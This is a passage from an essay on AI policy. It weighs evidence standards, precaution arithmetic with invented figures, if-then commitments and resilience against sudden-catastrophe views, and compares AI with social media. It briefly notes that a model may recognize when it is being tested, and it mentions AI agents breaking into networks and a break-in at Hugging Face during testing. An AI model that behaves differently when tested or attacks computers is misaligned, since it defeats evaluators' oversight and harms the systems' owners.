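Opponents may also find that they disagree less than they thought. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, describes a 2025 workshop where forecasters who expect AI to transform the world within a decade met Kapoor, who, like Narayanan, expects gradual change. They looked for strong disagreements about the near future and could not find any. The two camps are now working on measurements that would show early on which forecast is coming true.

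### Data that the company does not control

Outsiders can test a chatbot for political slant by sending it thousands of matched questions about two candidates, which is easier than looking for bias in someone's private Facebook feed. But they cannot see other people's conversations, so only the company knows how many voters encounter the chatbot's arguments. It could publish weekly counts of conversations about the election without revealing what anyone wrote, and an independent auditor could check those counts against a sample of conversations.

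Some evidence may never exist unless the law requires it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice warning companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. The paper recommends 15 measures that would produce evidence, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. An employee's testimony might be the best available evidence of a secret political instruction.

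LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds important limits in the European rules and warns that incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face could go unreported. An analyst should therefore be slow to lower an estimate just because a company has reported no incidents, even where reporting is mandatory.

### When a small probability justifies action

Believing that something is unlikely does not settle whether to guard against it. In the simplest case, a precaution is worth taking if the probability of the harm times the loss exceeds the cost of the precaution. Most precautions remove only part of a risk, so the rule becomes:

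p × L × r > C

Here *p* is the probability, *L* the loss, *r* the share of the risk that the precaution removes, and *C* its cost, including any harm it does.

Suppose that a secretly manipulated presidential election would do $200 billion of damage. The table compares two precautions, again with invented numbers.

| Precaution | Share of risk removed | Cost | Worth taking if the probability is above |
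|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests and protection for whistleblowers | 50% | $20 million | 0.02% |
| A ban on chatbots discussing politics | 90% | $2 billion | 1.1% |

At the revised probability of about 0.05 percent, the tests would prevent an average of $52 million in damage, well above their cost, while the ban would prevent about $95 million, far less than its cost. The original estimate of 0.21 percent was four times as high but leads to the same decisions, so people who disagree about the probability could still agree on what to do.

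In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, one participant argued that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying calls for the same response as a 25 percent chance. That is true of any precaution already worthwhile at 1 percent, but not of a very expensive one that would be worth taking only if the danger were much more likely.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for catastrophic risks. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that nobody has the similar past events or the precise model needed to calculate the probability of a catastrophe. Expert guesses can differ by orders of magnitude, and restrictions on AI might even make a catastrophe more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor also think a government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

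These are good reasons to distrust a precise answer, but a government that does nothing is also making a bet about the risk. Analysts can reduce the problem by calculating the probability at which a precaution becomes worthwhile, as in the table, and checking whether any reasonable estimate falls below it. This resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

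Reversible measures need less evidence than permanent ones, so a law could require political tests of chatbots for two years and then expire unless legislators renewed it. *Radical Optionality* argues for keeping options open because nobody knows what advanced AI will be able to do, but warns that delay has its own risks. A company can release a postponed product later, but it cannot always undo a release. However, a temporary restriction may last longer than planned, and people go without a useful product while it is postponed.

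An if-then commitment is a promise to take a particular action if a measurement reaches a stated level. A company might promise that if outside testers find its chatbot favoring a candidate by more than an agreed amount, it will publish the chatbot's instructions and warn users within two days. People who think the chatbot will never reach that level can accept the promise because they don't expect to have to act on it. The commitment is useful only if someone outside the company does the measuring and the trigger comes early enough to prevent the harm.

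### Whether to wait for evidence

Casper and colleagues criticize a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, which argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to undo. Casper and colleagues object mainly that the available evidence is biased, because companies disclose selectively, researchers study what is easy to measure, and there is no data on disasters that have never happened.

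The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986. If the chance of disaster had been 28 percent per launch, nine successes in a row would still have happened about 5 percent of the time (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05), so that record could not rule out a very dangerous shuttle. Several years without an AI catastrophe are even weaker evidence about the future, because AI systems keep changing.

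Casper and colleagues also note that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation, and that five of the article's 17 authors had ties to AI companies that it did not disclose. The article should have disclosed them. But a self-interested person can still make a sound argument, and the tobacco industry's calls for evidence do not show that every such call is insincere.

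Casper and colleagues' most useful proposal is to separate two kinds of rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, much as a food law might ban an ingredient. Process rules govern how developers work, much as a food law might require nutrition labels. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules now.

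There is now a good deal of agreement on process rules. Bommasani's group has since urged governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure and protect outside researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor also support "evidence-seeking policies", and both camps in the Asterisk article favor transparency and independent audits. Such rules cost money, and companies can fill in forms without learning anything, but the rules cost much less than a ban.

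The remaining dispute is mainly about restrictions on releasing AI. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, meaning a society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they suggest better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and more help for hospitals and schools to defend their computers. These measures work whether or not an attacker uses AI. They think that limiting access to powerful models would help for only a few months, because freely downloadable models soon catch up, and that longer limits would require ever more government control. They cite American attempts to restrict encryption software, which courts and officials eventually reversed and which could have held back online banking and shopping.

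People who fear a sudden catastrophe answer that resilience depends on surviving the first failure. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years, AI will start improving itself so quickly that current judgments about its limits will no longer matter. If that happened, society might have no chance to learn from smaller accidents first.

The strength of each argument depends on the harm. Learning from experience is a reasonable strategy for chatbot persuasion, because voters can correct a manipulated election at the next one if the winner allows a fair vote, but it is a poor strategy for a disease that could kill millions before anyone understood what had gone wrong. For such a harm, a government may have to act on evidence about the early steps alone. It should then explain which later steps remain untested and prefer measures it can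 withdraw. Screening DNA orders meets this test, because the case for it does not depend on proof that AI helps amateurs make weapons.

### Where the comparison with social media fails

Research on social media is a fairly good guide to chatbot persuasion, because both work only if people encounter the material and change their minds. It is a poor guide to AI agents that attack computers, because an agent that breaks into a hospital's network can do damage without persuading anyone. The small effects of feeds on political attitudes are therefore no reason to worry less about such attacks.

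Critics said social media was already causing harm, so researchers could look for victims. The worst harms predicted from AI have never happened. The studies that weakened claims about filter bubbles do not make those predictions less likely to be true, but they are a good reason to ask anyone making one to write down each step that would lead to the harm.

AI also differs from social media in how fast it has spread and in what it does. *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (Vykhrest, 2025) points out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and that the newest systems make decisions and act, whereas social media mainly spread what users had posted. Vykhrest, who used to work on safety at TikTok, still thinks that much of what platforms learned applies to AI, such as building safety in from the start. That advice may well apply even where the harms of AI differ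 in size from those of social media.

AI is easier to study than social media feeds were because researchers can test a model's knowledge, persuasiveness and tendency to break rules before its release. They seldom had a chance to test a new feed before millions of people used it. If researchers had run such tests on YouTube's recommender, there would be less argument now about what it did before 2019.

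Testing before release also has limits. A model may recognize that it is being tested, and the test itself can be dangerous, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Laboratory tests also can't show how millions of people will use a chatbot during a campaign. A company could partly solve this last problem by giving a new model to a randomly chosen tenth of its users a few months before everyone else. Researchers could then compare the two groups' political opinions before the rest got access.
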